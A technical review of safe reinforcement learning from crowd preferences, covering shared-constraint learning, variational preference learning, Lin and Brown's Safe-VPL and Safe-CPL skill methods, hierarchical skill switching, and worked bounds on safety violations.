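The taste problem would be much smaller if the designer knew what each person was trying to do. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) assume the designer knows this in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They use demonstrations from safe experts on several tasks, and each task's reward, to look for one constraint that all the experts respected. If a policy could have earned more reward by crossing a room but the expert walked around it, the room is probably off limits. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) had used the same idea in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, but their method also required knowing how the environment responds to actions.

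Kim and colleagues' algorithm trains one policy per task to maximise that task's reward under the current constraint. It then changes the constraint to penalise what these policies do and the experts don't, and repeats both steps. Because each task's reward is known, a difference in goals explains part of the difference in behaviour, and the constraint only has to account for the rest.

A constraint learned from a single task can forbid everything the expert had no reason to do. Kim and colleagues tested a simulated four-legged robot on ten tasks in a maze, where it could walk through walls but incurred a cost of 1 for each step inside one. A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking their maximum, did not work either. Training one constraint on all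 ten tasks together recovered most of the maze, and the policies matched the experts' reward and safety. The demonstrations and the test used the same ten tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer to a new task.

Their theory covers new tasks. Identifying the constraint exactly could take as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 for a grid of 100 cells with four moves. A weaker guarantee, which limits the average violation across new tasks, needs only enough tasks drawn at random from the same source as the new ones. The number of tasks required grows with the square of the episode length.

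Even with known rewards, a single shared penalty may not exist. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove this for constrained problems in general in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. The delivery robot's two routes are an example. The best policy within a budget of 0.1 can be optimal under a penalty only if the penalty exactly cancels the shortcut's advantage. That penalty is 6 when the shortcut earns 10 and 36 when it earns 40, so no single penalty works for both tasks. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling the constraint separately for each task. Lin and Brown's model avoids it by allowing no violations, so any penalty above 36 would work for both tasks.

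Lindner and colleagues don't need to know the rewards. They treat any mixture of the demonstrated behaviours as safe, since a mixture of policies that each stay within budget also stays within budget on average. They then optimise the new task within that set. This approach is cautious, because the policy can do the new task well only if some mixture of the demonstrations does. It also needs demonstrations known to be safe, whereas a crowd's log includes dangerous behaviour and records only which of two segments someone preferred.

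Lin and Brown's log also keeps each person's answers together in sets of 16 comparisons, though it doesn't record what the person wanted. A pooled reward model ignores this grouping, while their skill-based method uses it to infer the different goals.

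## How are reusable skills learned from crowd preferences?

Lin and Brown try to learn a separate behaviour, or *skill*, for each of people's goals instead of pooling the answers. A skill is a low-level policy $\pi(a\mid s,z')$. The *latent variable* $z'$, a vector of four numbers in their experiments, selects how the agent behaves. The delivery robot might drive fast with one value of $z'$ and slowly with another, while keeping out of danger in both cases. Nobody writes down what the values mean. Lin and Brown infer them from the comparisons using *variational preference learning*, which other researchers designed for personalisation.

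### Inferring what a person wants

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) consider machines such as a robot that puts away dishes, where households differ on where the dishes should go. Their method needs a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but not the person's name or goal. This record is easy to keep when people answer questions in batches.

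Let $S$ be a group of comparisons from one person. A training step goes as follows:

1. A network called the *encoder*, $q_\psi$, takes the clips and answers in $S$ and outputs a Gaussian distribution over $z'$.
2. The algorithm draws a value of $z'$ from that distribution.
3. A reward model $\hat r(s,a,z')$ scores both clips in each comparison, with $z'$ as an extra input.
4. The Bradley-Terry model turns the scores into a probability for each of the person's answers, and gradient descent adjusts both networks.

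The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb E_{z'\sim q_\psi(z'\mid S)}\Big[\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)\in S}\log \hat P(y\mid\sigma^1,\sigma^2,z')\Big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\psi(z'\mid S)\,\|\,p(z')\big),$$

where $y$ is the person's answer. The first term is high when the model predicts the answers well. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this person lies from a *prior* $p(z')$ that is the same for everyone. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the answers averaged over every possible $z'$. That integral is intractable, and the expression above is a lower bound on its logarithm.

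The divergence is there because the encoder receives the very answers that the reward model has to predict. If information were free, the encoder could simply pack the answers into $z'$. (*SynthesizeMe!*, a later project on language models, guards against this in another way. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), the reward model has to predict the same user's answers to further pairs.)

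In the last section's crowd, 80% of the data comes from someone who likes speed and 20% from someone who likes to go slowly. For a choice between a fast and a slow safe trajectory, the best single prediction is 80% for fast, with an average loss of 0.50. If $z'$ identifies the person, the loss can fall almost to 0, but the average divergence rises by at least 0.50, the amount of information needed to tell the two people apart. In a group with only one such comparison, the reduction in loss and the added divergence cancel. With four, the loss falls by 2.0 and the added divergence can still be about 0.50, so it is better to separate the two people.

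Comparisons that everyone answers the same way don't help with this. The four trajectories in that example form six possible pairs. Four of these set a safe trajectory against an unsafe one, and only the other two reveal the person's taste. With random pairs, a group of two comparisons has a 44% chance of revealing nothing about taste, while a group of 16 has about a 0.15% chance. Poddar and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulated kitchen-tidying task, where the robot put more objects in the right place after asking more questions. When they chose questions whose answers should give the most information about $z'$, they needed only half as many to match the performance of random questions.

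All the users were simulated. In a maze where users wanted the agent to go to different places, a single reward model averaged the goals, and the resulting policy went to the wrong one. A policy with a latent variable did about as well as one that was given the goal. On language data, the latent-variable method still predicted preferences better than a pooled model when a quarter of the answers used to identify the user were wrong. The advantage disappeared when half were wrong, because the answers then carried no information.

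The learned rewards can also have very different scales for different values of $z'$, which makes it hard to train one policy on all of them. Poddar and colleagues replace the reward of a state with its average probability of beating a sample of other states, which always lies between 0 and 1. This amounts to a Borda count for one person. The replacement helps training but discards severity, because a state that loses nearly every comparison scores close to 0 whether its danger is mild or terrible. Lin and Brown's equations keep the raw reward.

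### Safe-VPL

Lin and Brown's first method, Safe-VPL, trains the encoder and reward model in this way and then trains the skills offline. It samples values of $z'$ from the prior and computes $\hat r(s,a,z')$ for the steps in logged trajectories. It then uses those rewards to train a single network, $\pi(a\mid s,z')$, for the whole range of skills with implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm.

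If everyone's penalty for danger is large enough to outweigh their personal goals, any subset of the crowd's answers still favours safe trajectories over unsafe ones. Lin and Brown conclude that the reward for every value of $z'$ ranks safe above unsafe, given unlimited data. They also prove a result about taste. Suppose at most a share $\epsilon$ of the answers that the encoder assigns to one person's latent value really came from other people. The learned reward then orders two trajectories as that person would if their places in the person's ranking differ by more than

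$$|\mathcal T|\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $|\mathcal T|$ is the number of trajectories. With 1,000 trajectories and 10% of answers in the wrong place, the guarantee covers only pairs more than 111 places apart. Pairs of a safe and an unsafe trajectory don't need it, because the misplaced answers agree about those as well. In theory, then, a poor encoder should blur people's tastes long before it harms safety.

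The method needs a lot of data. The main experiments used 5,000 groups of 16 comparisons for each goal in the crowd, or 160,000 comparisons with two goals and 320,000 with four. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, people would need roughly 130 to 440 hours to make them.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Safe-VPL assumes that people compare clips by the total reward in each. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people instead judge the quality of the decisions. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before an unavoidable crash. The other starts with the car about to crash and shows it escaping with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

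To state this exactly, let $V^*(s)$ be the expected total reward from state $s$ if the agent acts optimally from then on, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the same quantity if it first takes action $a$. The *optimal advantage* is $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The *regret* of a segment is the sum of these shortfalls, $-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$. The regret-based model keeps the Bradley-Terry form and changes only the score:

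$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=g\Big(\sum_t A^*(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t A^*(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big).$$

Suppose the crash has a reward of −10 and the scrape has a reward of −1. The first clip has a total reward of 0 but a regret of 10, because the car started in a safe position and gave it up. The second has a total reward of −1 but a regret of 0, because a scrape was the best outcome still available. The total-reward model gives the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred, while the regret model gives it a chance of about 0.005%.

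This difference matters for safety. Haroon and Fleming's policies learned to approach obstacles from clips that counted as safe only because they ended before the collision. A person who judges by regret would rate such clips lower. But judging by regret is harder, because people must be able to recognise a good decision. For example, someone who doesn't notice the wall can't tell that the first driver has made a mistake.

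Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted real people's choices better in a grid-world delivery game. If this holds for people in general, a reward model such as Safe-VPL's, when fitted to human answers, would be learning something close to the optimal advantage, $A^*$, instead of a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) finds that treating $A^*$ as a reward does little harm if the designer avoids a particular pitfall, because the policy that maximises the advantage is also the best policy for the original reward.

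### From advantage to policy

The regret model also makes it possible to skip the reward model. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a bonus of $-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ at each step for keeping its behaviour varied. With this bonus, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$. Dividing by the total over all actions makes the probabilities add up to 1, and that total turns out to be $e^{V^*(s)/\alpha}$. Therefore

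$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{e^{V^*(s)/\alpha}}=e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

The advantage in the preference model can now give way to the log-probability of the action. Let $f(\sigma)=\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ be the score of a segment. For a preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and a rejected one $\sigma^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{f(\sigma^+)}}{e^{f(\sigma^+)}+e^{\lambda f(\sigma^-)}}.$$

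With $\lambda=1$, this loss is the regret-based model with the policy in place of the advantage. Minimising it is ordinary supervised learning, with no reward model and no trial and error. Because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, the loss also avoids the free constant in learned rewards. That constant can change which policy is best when episodes vary in length. In an example from Knox and colleagues, the agent gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes it +1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal, even though comparisons of equally long clips stay the same.

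Gong and colleagues derive the scores in PreSa from a version of the same argument, replacing the bonus for varied behaviour with a penalty for departing from the reference policy.

The factor $\lambda$ discourages the policy from favouring actions that are missing from a finite log. Suppose the log contains only the safe route and the shortcut at a fork, and a person prefers the safe route. One policy takes the safe route with probability 0.5, the shortcut with probability 0.2 and some untried action with probability 0.3. Another takes them with probabilities 0.05, 0.02 and 0.93. With $\alpha=\lambda=1$, both policies have a loss of 0.34, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two logged actions, even though the second policy nearly always does something that nobody has judged. With $\lambda=0.5$, the losses become 0.64 and 1.34, so training favours the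 policy that stays closer to the log. Lin and Brown used 0.5 in four of their six environments and 1 in Reach and Run, which therefore lacked this protection.

In Hejna and colleagues' tests with simulated robot arms, the method beat the earlier approaches on five of six tasks when each clip appeared in only one comparison. It was also faster, taking 10.2 hours to learn from images, compared with 16.5 for a rival that had to learn a reward function and two value functions as well as a policy. A program made the comparisons in those tests by computing regret, which suits the method. Results were mixed with 100 or 500 real human preferences on simulated walking and hopping. The method clearly beat the same rival on one Hopper dataset (109 against 89 on a normalised scale) and clearly lost on one Walker dataset (48 against 72). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the Walker answers don't follow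 the regret model, because a single person gave them according to rules planned in advance.

### Safe-CPL

Lin and Brown's second method, Safe-CPL, uses this loss in variational preference learning. The policy becomes $\pi(a\mid s,z')$, and its score $f(\sigma\mid z')$ replaces the total reward in predicting each answer. In principle, the encoder and the skills could be trained together without a reward model.

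Joint training made the policy unstable, so Lin and Brown first train the encoder with a reward model, exactly as in Safe-VPL. They then discard the reward model, freeze the encoder and train only the policy. Safe-CPL therefore learns a reward only to get a good encoder, and the skills never depend on that reward directly.

Safe-CPL has the practical advantage of needing only the clips in the comparisons, while Safe-VPL also uses the full log of trajectories. To compare the two methods fairly, Lin and Brown trained a version of Safe-VPL on the clips alone. The next table gives the results on new tasks, after a high-level policy had learned to choose among the skills. Rewards and costs are on the same scale as in the reward-combination results.

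| Method | Data for training the skills | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-VPL | Full log | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Safe-VPL | Clips from the comparisons | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Safe-CPL | Clips from the comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The extra data mostly helped task reward. The whole rise in average cost came from Reach, where cost rose from 0.14 to 0.23. Safe-CPL's average also does not show its weak result on Ant, where its reward was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for Safe-VPL on the same amount of data.

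However, the two methods learned from different answers. Safe-VPL's simulated people compared total rewards, while Safe-CPL's compared regret. To compute regret, Lin and Brown had to train an agent on each person's full reward, including the safety penalty, until it converged. Each method therefore received answers that fitted its own assumptions, so we can't tell from the table which would do better with real people.

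The main experiments also simplified the problem by having all the simulated people judge the same pairs of clips, whereas most people in a real crowd would see different ones. When Lin and Brown gave each goal its own clips, with the same total number of comparisons, Safe-VPL's average cost barely changed (0.02 to 0.03), but Safe-CPL's rose from 0.02 to 0.10. They call this a slight degradation, which is fair relative to an unsafe agent's cost of 1, but it is still a fivefold increase. The encoder probably didn't cause it, since both methods train the encoder in the same way and only Safe-CPL's cost rose much.

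### Why small groups are unsafe

Lin and Brown also made the groups smaller while keeping the total number of comparisons the same. Task reward changed relatively little, but safety became much worse. Their theory about encoder errors would suggest the opposite.

Their explanation is that a small group contains too little information about the person, so $z'$ comes to describe the particular clips instead. For example, a group might contain a single comparison between two dangerous trips, one with one violation and the other with five. Any sensible person would pick the first. If the encoder gives this group its own latent value, the reward model only has to score one violation above five. Nothing in the group indicates that a trip with no violations would be better still. The less dangerous trip becomes the example of good behaviour for that value of $z'$, and the skill trained on it can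 be unsafe.

Larger groups prevent this by putting safe and unsafe clips side by side in the same context. If half the clips are unsafe, a random pair has a 50% chance of containing one of each, so a group of one comparison has a 50% chance of giving no direct evidence that safe beats unsafe. That chance falls to 6% for a group of four and about 0.002% for a group of 16. The proof that every latent value ranks safe above unsafe assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't cover the case where some latent values have no comparisons between safe and unsafe clips.

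The divergence term should discourage the encoder from describing clips, but how well it works depends on its weight. In the example with the fast and slow drivers, the gain from encoding a single disputed answer equals the penalty when the weight is 1, and exceeds it at any lower weight. Poddar and colleagues repeatedly moved the weight between 0 and 1 during training, and Lin and Brown built on their code and kept its default settings unless they stated otherwise. Weights below 1 may partly explain why small groups did so much harm, though Lin and Brown don't test this.

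Using fewer full-size groups also hurt safety more than task reward. Training the skills for less time lowered task reward slightly and left safety about the same. Someone with a limited budget should therefore cut computing time before reducing the number of comparisons, and ask each person many questions.

### Skills from other sources

Most methods extract reusable skills from demonstrations or have an agent discover them by exploring. In *Skill Preferences* (2022), Wang and colleagues combine demonstrations with human judgement. Lin and Brown describe the method as extracting skills from demonstrations and using preferences to specify the later task. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana emphasise that the preferences also help select which skills to extract. In either case, the variety of skills depends on what the demonstrators did, and any safety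 depends on whether the demonstrations and preferences reflect safe behaviour.

Hussonnois and colleagues' own method, HaSD, needs no demonstrations. The agent practises in the environment, and its reward has two parts:

$$r=w\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)+\big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)^{\top}z'.$$

The first part is a reward model, weighted by $w$, that is fitted to a person's comparisons during training. The second part encourages diversity. A learned function $\phi$ maps each state to a point in the same space as $z'$, and the agent receives more reward the further it moves in the direction of $z'$. Different values of $z'$ therefore send the agent to different places, some of which may be dangerous.

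Choosing the weight $w$ raises the same difficulty as choosing a fixed penalty. A low weight lets skills pass through hazards to increase diversity, while a very high one keeps them acceptable but makes them more alike. Hussonnois and colleagues offer a version that gives the policy $w$ as an input, so a user can choose the trade-off after training without collecting more comparisons.

In a simulated room with hazardous areas, HaSD's skills avoided the hazards and still covered the safe areas well. A method with no human input covered more of the room, including the hazards. Hussonnois and colleagues also tested HaSD on Safety Gymnasium robots. By default, a program supplied an unlimited number of preferences, but one experiment used real human feedback. In the safety experiments, the preferences were only about safety. The agent begins with $w=0$ because its early behaviour is too aimless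 to be worth judging. During that phase nothing discourages it from entering hazards, so the method is best suited to a simulator.

Two other skill-based methods, SAFER and Safe Skill Planning, use demonstration data with safety information. Like the learned cost functions described earlier, they require someone to separate safety from the task before training starts.

| Method | Source of the different skills | Source of the safety signal |
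|---|---|---|
| Safe-VPL | Different goals in the crowd, plus a log of trajectories | Mixed preferences, grouped by person |
| Safe-CPL | Different goals in the crowd | Mixed preferences, grouped by person |
| Skill Preferences | Demonstrations | Human preferences, as far as they reflect safety |
| HaSD | A diversity reward and practice in the environment | Safety-only preferences, collected during training |
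| SAFER and Safe Skill Planning | Demonstrations | Safety information supplied with the demonstrations |

The two crowd methods appear to need the least, but they also depend on the log containing safe and competent behaviour. An offline method can't easily learn a safe way to reach a destination if no logged trip comes close to one. In their experiments, Lin and Brown supplied plenty of this behaviour by training agents on each of the crowd's goals, with the true safety penalty switched on for the second half of training, and logging everything those agents did. An operator who can't write down the safety penalty can't train such agents and would have to find safe trips elsewhere, perhaps from careful human drivers.

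## How are skills combined for a new task, and does safety survive?

Lin and Brown intend their skills for tasks that nobody in the crowd had in mind. For each new task, a *high-level policy* $\pi_h$ learns which skill to run in each state, using only the task reward. In their conference slides, Lin and Brown say that the high-level policy solves the task while the skills, now fixed, provide the safety.

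### Training the high-level policy

At each step, $\pi_h$ takes in the state $s$ and outputs a latent variable $z'=\pi_h(s)$. The frozen skill network $\pi_l$ then produces the action, $a\sim\pi_l(a\mid s,z')$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_h}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

so the search covers only behaviour that some sequence of skills can produce.

Lin and Brown use TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. It learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the task reward still to come after an action, and then adjusts the policy to make $Q$ larger. The gradient passes through $Q$ and the skill network, but only $\pi_h$ changes. When the agent can collect new experience, the loss is

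$$\mathcal L_{\text{online}}=-\mathbb E\big[Q(s,a)+\beta_{\text{reg}}\log p(z')\big],$$

where $p$ is the prior over latent variables and $\beta_{\text{reg}}$ is a weight.

The prior term discourages latent values far from those the skill network was trained on. The network still outputs actions for such values, but these actions are extrapolations and may be unsafe, and a policy that maximises task reward will use them if they yield high reward. For a Gaussian prior, $\log p(z')$ equals a constant minus $\tfrac12\|u\|^2$, where $u$ is the latent vector's distance from the prior mean in each dimension, measured in standard deviations. The term therefore penalises the squared distance from the mean.

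A hard limit also keeps each component of $u$ between −3 and 3. About 99% of draws from the four-dimensional prior fall inside this box, but the limit alone would still allow latent values on which the skills have hardly trained. The box's corners, for example, are 6 units from the mean, and only about three draws in ten million are that far out. The prior term discourages such values. Its penalty is $18\beta_{\text{reg}}$ at a corner, compared with an average of $2\beta_{\text{reg}}$ for draws from the prior.

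Offline training takes its states $s_D$ and actions $a_D$ from the log and adds a behaviour-cloning term:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{offline}}=-\mathbb E\big[Q(s_D,a)+\beta_{\text{reg}}\log p(z')-\beta_{\text{BC}}\|a-a_D\|^2\big].$$

The paper has a plus sign before the last term, which would reward the policy for moving away from the log, but this is presumably a misprint because the term is meant to discourage unfamiliar actions. The cloning term can also push the policy towards unsafe actions, because half of the logged steps came from agents training without the safety penalty. The frozen skills limit this, since $\pi_h$ can copy an unsafe action only as closely as some skill allows. Lin and Brown tuned $\beta_{\text{BC}}$ for each environment, trying values from 1 to 2,000. Someone without a cost function would have to tune it on task reward alone.

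In tests with $\beta_{\text{reg}}$ from 0 to 10, higher weights made the policy safer but less flexible, while lower weights improved task reward with a mild loss of safety. Even at lower weights, safety costs stayed far below those of an agent trained directly on the task reward. This weight is therefore easier to set than the one in reward combination, where too low a value removes most of the protection. The defaults were 1 for offline and 0.01 for online training.

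The method can only solve tasks that the skills cover. In Reach, each member of the simulated crowd wanted the ball to go to one of the four corners of a square. Lin and Brown chose these goals because a policy can combine them to reach any point in between. If everyone had wanted one of the two left-hand corners, no combination would be likely to reach the right-hand side.

One of their theorems tries to relate the quality of a skill to $\epsilon$, the largest share of a latent value's answers that the encoder has wrongly assigned to it. The theorem treats the learned score as a Borda count and limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the ideal and learned trajectory distributions to

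$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\alpha'^2},$$

where a lower temperature $\alpha'$ makes a skill favour high-scoring trajectories more strongly. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\alpha'=1$, the limit is 0.005. But Borda counts lie between 0 and 1, so at this temperature the best trajectory is at most 2.7 times as likely as the worst, and the skill is barely selective. At $\alpha'=0.01$, the skill is selective but the limit is 50, which is too large to be informative. The theorem also doesn't bound the reward that the combined policy earns on a new task.

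### Why switching might be safe

The safety proof uses the earlier result that, with unlimited data and a large enough penalty, the learned score for every latent value ranks safe trajectories above unsafe ones. A skill that is optimal for its score therefore produces only safe trajectories wherever safe ones exist. Any run of the combined policy is a sequence of segments, each produced by one skill, so if no segment contains an unsafe step, the whole run is safe, however often the policy switches skills.

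However, a skill can be optimal on its own trips and still behave badly in places it never visits. Suppose one of the delivery robot's skills uses a north corridor and another uses a south corridor. The south skill's actions in the north corridor don't affect its score, because it never goes there. If $\pi_h$ runs the north skill for ten steps and then switches to the south skill, the robot might drive into a wall. The proof therefore requires every skill to be optimal from every state that any sequence of skills can reach.

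Safe-VPL helps with this by training every skill on the whole log, including trips made for other goals. But switching between skills can still lead to states that no logged trip visited.

Other hierarchical methods track where a skill starts. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) trained policies to cross rooms with moving obstacles, while a planner chose the exit from each room. A policy that is safe from one door may be unsafe from another, so the planner has to record which door the robot entered through. The planner's choices also change how often the robot uses each door. To reuse guarantees for individual rooms, Delgrange and colleagues estimated these frequencies under a random planner.

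*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) restricts skills more explicitly than Lin and Brown's method, in which $\pi_h$ can start any skill in any state. Each skill has a set of allowed starting states, a maximum duration, and safety constraints that it must satisfy throughout.

### Dead ends

Even a flawless skill can't prevent an accident that an earlier skill has made unavoidable. Suppose a robot moves three cells per step and can slow down by one cell per step. Once it starts braking, it covers another $2+1=3$ cells before it stops. If a hazard is three cells ahead, the robot can no longer avoid it, even though it hasn't done anything unsafe yet.

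*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem using the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. If every skill takes only actions that keep the system inside the kernel, from any state in it, then $\pi_h$ can switch between skills at any step without causing a failure. This condition is stronger than requiring a clip to contain no unsafe steps, because such a clip can end with the robot three cells from the hazard and already unable to avoid it.

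Training can teach a skill to avoid actions that lead to accidents later. Safe-VPL uses reinforcement learning, which takes later rewards into account, and Safe-CPL learns from regret, which already counts against an action that makes a later accident unavoidable. But discounting can weaken a distant penalty, so a penalty that works when danger is immediate can be much too small when danger develops slowly. Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove that, if failure always follows within $T_f$ steps of leaving the kernel, a finite penalty can make every optimal policy safe. Their formula for a sufficient penalty includes the factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$. With $T_f=50$, this factor is about 1.7 for a discount factor of 0.99, but 194 for a discount factor of 0.9.

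A further problem is that Safe-CPL's theory describes policies that receive a bonus for varied behaviour, which give every action some probability, including unsafe ones. Suppose an unsafe action's advantage is 10 below that of the only alternative, with $\alpha=1$. The policy then chooses the unsafe action with a probability of about $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045. If the same choice comes up at each of 1,000 steps, about 4% of episodes contain a violation, even though the policy is optimal.

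*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) proves that no finite penalty removes this difference exactly, although larger penalties can make it as small as desired. It also shows that, once the penalty exceeds some finite value, always taking the policy's most probable action gives the same behaviour as in the constrained problem. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions and an environment without randomness.

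These problems caused little visible harm in Lin and Brown's simulations, where $\pi_h$ could switch at every step and average costs were low. The environments were probably forgiving, since an agent near a speed limit can usually slow down in time and the logs covered many situations. Heavy vehicles in traffic would be a harder test because they take longer to stop and other people are also moving.

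### Counting violations

Real skills are not optimal, so Lin and Brown also bound the number of violations. Let $\delta_z$ be the most by which a skill's expected score falls short of the best possible score for its latent value. If an episode uses at most $m$ skills, with latent values $z_1,\dots,z_m$, the theorem limits the expected number of violations $N$ to

$$N\le\frac{\delta_{z_1}+\dots+\delta_{z_m}}{K}.$$

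According to the proof, violations account for the entire shortfall in the worst case, and each one adds at least $K$ to it. This leaves out the reward that a violation can bring. With $K=10$, the delivery robot's shortcut scores $10-10=0$, while the safe route scores 4. A skill that always takes the shortcut is therefore 4 points short of the best score. By the theorem, it should commit at most $4/10=0.4$ violations per trip, but it commits one on every trip.

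To correct the bound for one skill, let $G(\pi)$ be its expected personal reward and $V(\pi)$ its expected number of violations. Its score is $G(\pi)-KV(\pi)$. If the best policy $\pi^*$ is safe, then

$$\delta\ge G(\pi^*)-G(\pi)+K\,V(\pi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V(\pi)\le\frac{\delta+G(\pi)-G(\pi^*)}{K}.$$

For the shortcut, this gives $(4+10-4)/10=1$, which is correct. If the policy's extra personal reward is at most $g$ per violation, with $g<K$, the bound becomes

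$$V(\pi)\le\frac{\delta}{K-g}.$$

Here $g=6$, the shortcut's advantage in task reward. The next table applies both bounds to a skill that always takes the shortcut.

| $K$ | Score of the shortcut | Shortfall $\delta$ | Violations allowed by $\delta/K$ | Violations allowed by $\delta/(K-g)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 100 | −90 | 94 | 0.94 | 1 |

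The original bound is nearly right when $K$ is much larger than the gain from a violation, but the experiments used $K=10$. On HalfCheetah, an online agent trained only on the task reward earned about 5,400 more per episode than the safe oracle and committed about 980 violations. It gained roughly 5.5 per violation, so the net loss from each was only about 4.5. With that gain, a given shortfall could correspond to more than twice as many violations as the theorem allows.

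Frequent switching also makes the bound very loose. If $\pi_h$ chooses a new skill at each of 1,000 steps, the theorem guarantees at most one violation only when the skills fall short by no more than 0.01 on average. A skill's shortfall may also be much larger after a switch than when it begins from its usual starting states. Limiting the regret at each step would be better. If, in every state the policy reaches, the selected skill's expected regret is at most $\varepsilon$ and every unsafe action has a regret of at least $K-g$, then the chance of an unsafe action is at most $\varepsilon/(K-g)$ per step, and the expected number of violations over $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon/(K-g)$.

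In practice, a shortfall doesn't have to affect safety. Lin and Brown's less-trained skills earned somewhat less task reward but stayed about as safe, so most of their extra shortfall probably came from worse task performance.

### Does the learned score charge K?

Both bounds assume that the learned score subtracts $K$ for each violation, but the theory determines only the ranking, as with the pooled reward model. For example, a model that scores the safe route 1 and the shortcut 0.9 ranks them correctly. A skill that takes the shortcut then scores only 0.1 below the safe route, and dividing by $K=10$ gives an upper bound of 0.01 violations when the true number is 1.

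*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of rewards, while error rates reveal the size of the difference if people make random errors less often when it is larger, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Lin and Brown's theorems assume that people always choose the trajectory with the higher score, so the theorems establish no relation between the learned penalty and $K$.

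Random errors would help only a little in estimating the size of the penalty. Suppose two clips have the same personal reward but one contains a violation with $K=10$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers the clip with the violation about once in 22,000 comparisons. With five violations, such a mistake would be too rare to appear in any realistic dataset. As in the pooled model, the size of the learned penalty would then depend mostly on regularisation.

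The bound should use a margin from the learned model. Let $\kappa>0$ be the smallest amount by which the best attainable learned score exceeds that of any unsafe trajectory. In an environment without randomness and with a fixed starting state, a skill with a learned shortfall of $\hat\delta$ produces an unsafe trajectory with probability at most $\hat\delta/\kappa$. In the example, this is $0.1/0.1=1$. But estimating $\kappa$ requires someone to identify unsafe trajectories, so checking the guarantee would require some binary safety labels even for a method without a separate safety signal.

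### When some harm is allowed

All of this assumes that nobody accepts any violations. If people instead accept a cumulative budget, switching can break it even when every skill stays within it. Lin and Brown give an example with two steps and a budget of 1:

| Behaviour | Cost at step 1 | Cost at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A throughout | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Skill B throughout | 0 | 1 | 1 |
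| Skill A, then skill B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With a budget of zero, every step must be safe, so any mixture of these steps is also safe. A positive budget limits the total across steps, and skills A and B can exceed it together because B's choice at step 2 doesn't depend on how much A has already used. If steps that use more of the budget earn more task reward, training also pushes the high-level policy toward such combinations.

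People may also have different budgets. If one person tolerates a cost of 5 and another tolerates 50, they agree only that a cost above 50 is unacceptable. Lin and Brown define the shared rule by the most permissive budget in the crowd. Similarly, when violations differ in severity, the crowd agrees only on those bad enough that everyone avoids them.

The proposed remedy is to run each skill for a fixed number of steps, $T'$, before choosing again. If one skill runs for the whole episode, the total cost stays within that skill's limit. Shorter intervals give a weaker guarantee. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, $T'$ is 100, and every skill keeps its cost to at most 20 from any starting state. The ten intervals could then incur a total cost of 200. To guarantee a total of at most 20, each interval would need a limit of 2.

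Longer intervals between skill switches make the agent less flexible. In Run, the crowd wants speeds of 0 and 5, while a new task may require any speed in between. A policy that switches often can approximate 2.5 by alternating between fast and slow skills. If it has to keep one skill for the whole episode, it needs a latent value that already produces the right speed.

With online training, longer intervals are easy to implement. The algorithm records each interval's starting state, chosen latent value, total task reward and final state, then learns the value of each choice from these records. An offline log doesn't contain latent values, so Lin and Brown suggest training another encoder to find the latent value that makes the logged actions most probable. But this encoder would assign some latent value to a dangerous segment that no safe skill would produce. The high-level policy might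 then credit a safe skill with that segment's reward and overestimate how well the skill does the task. Lin and Brown don't test longer intervals.

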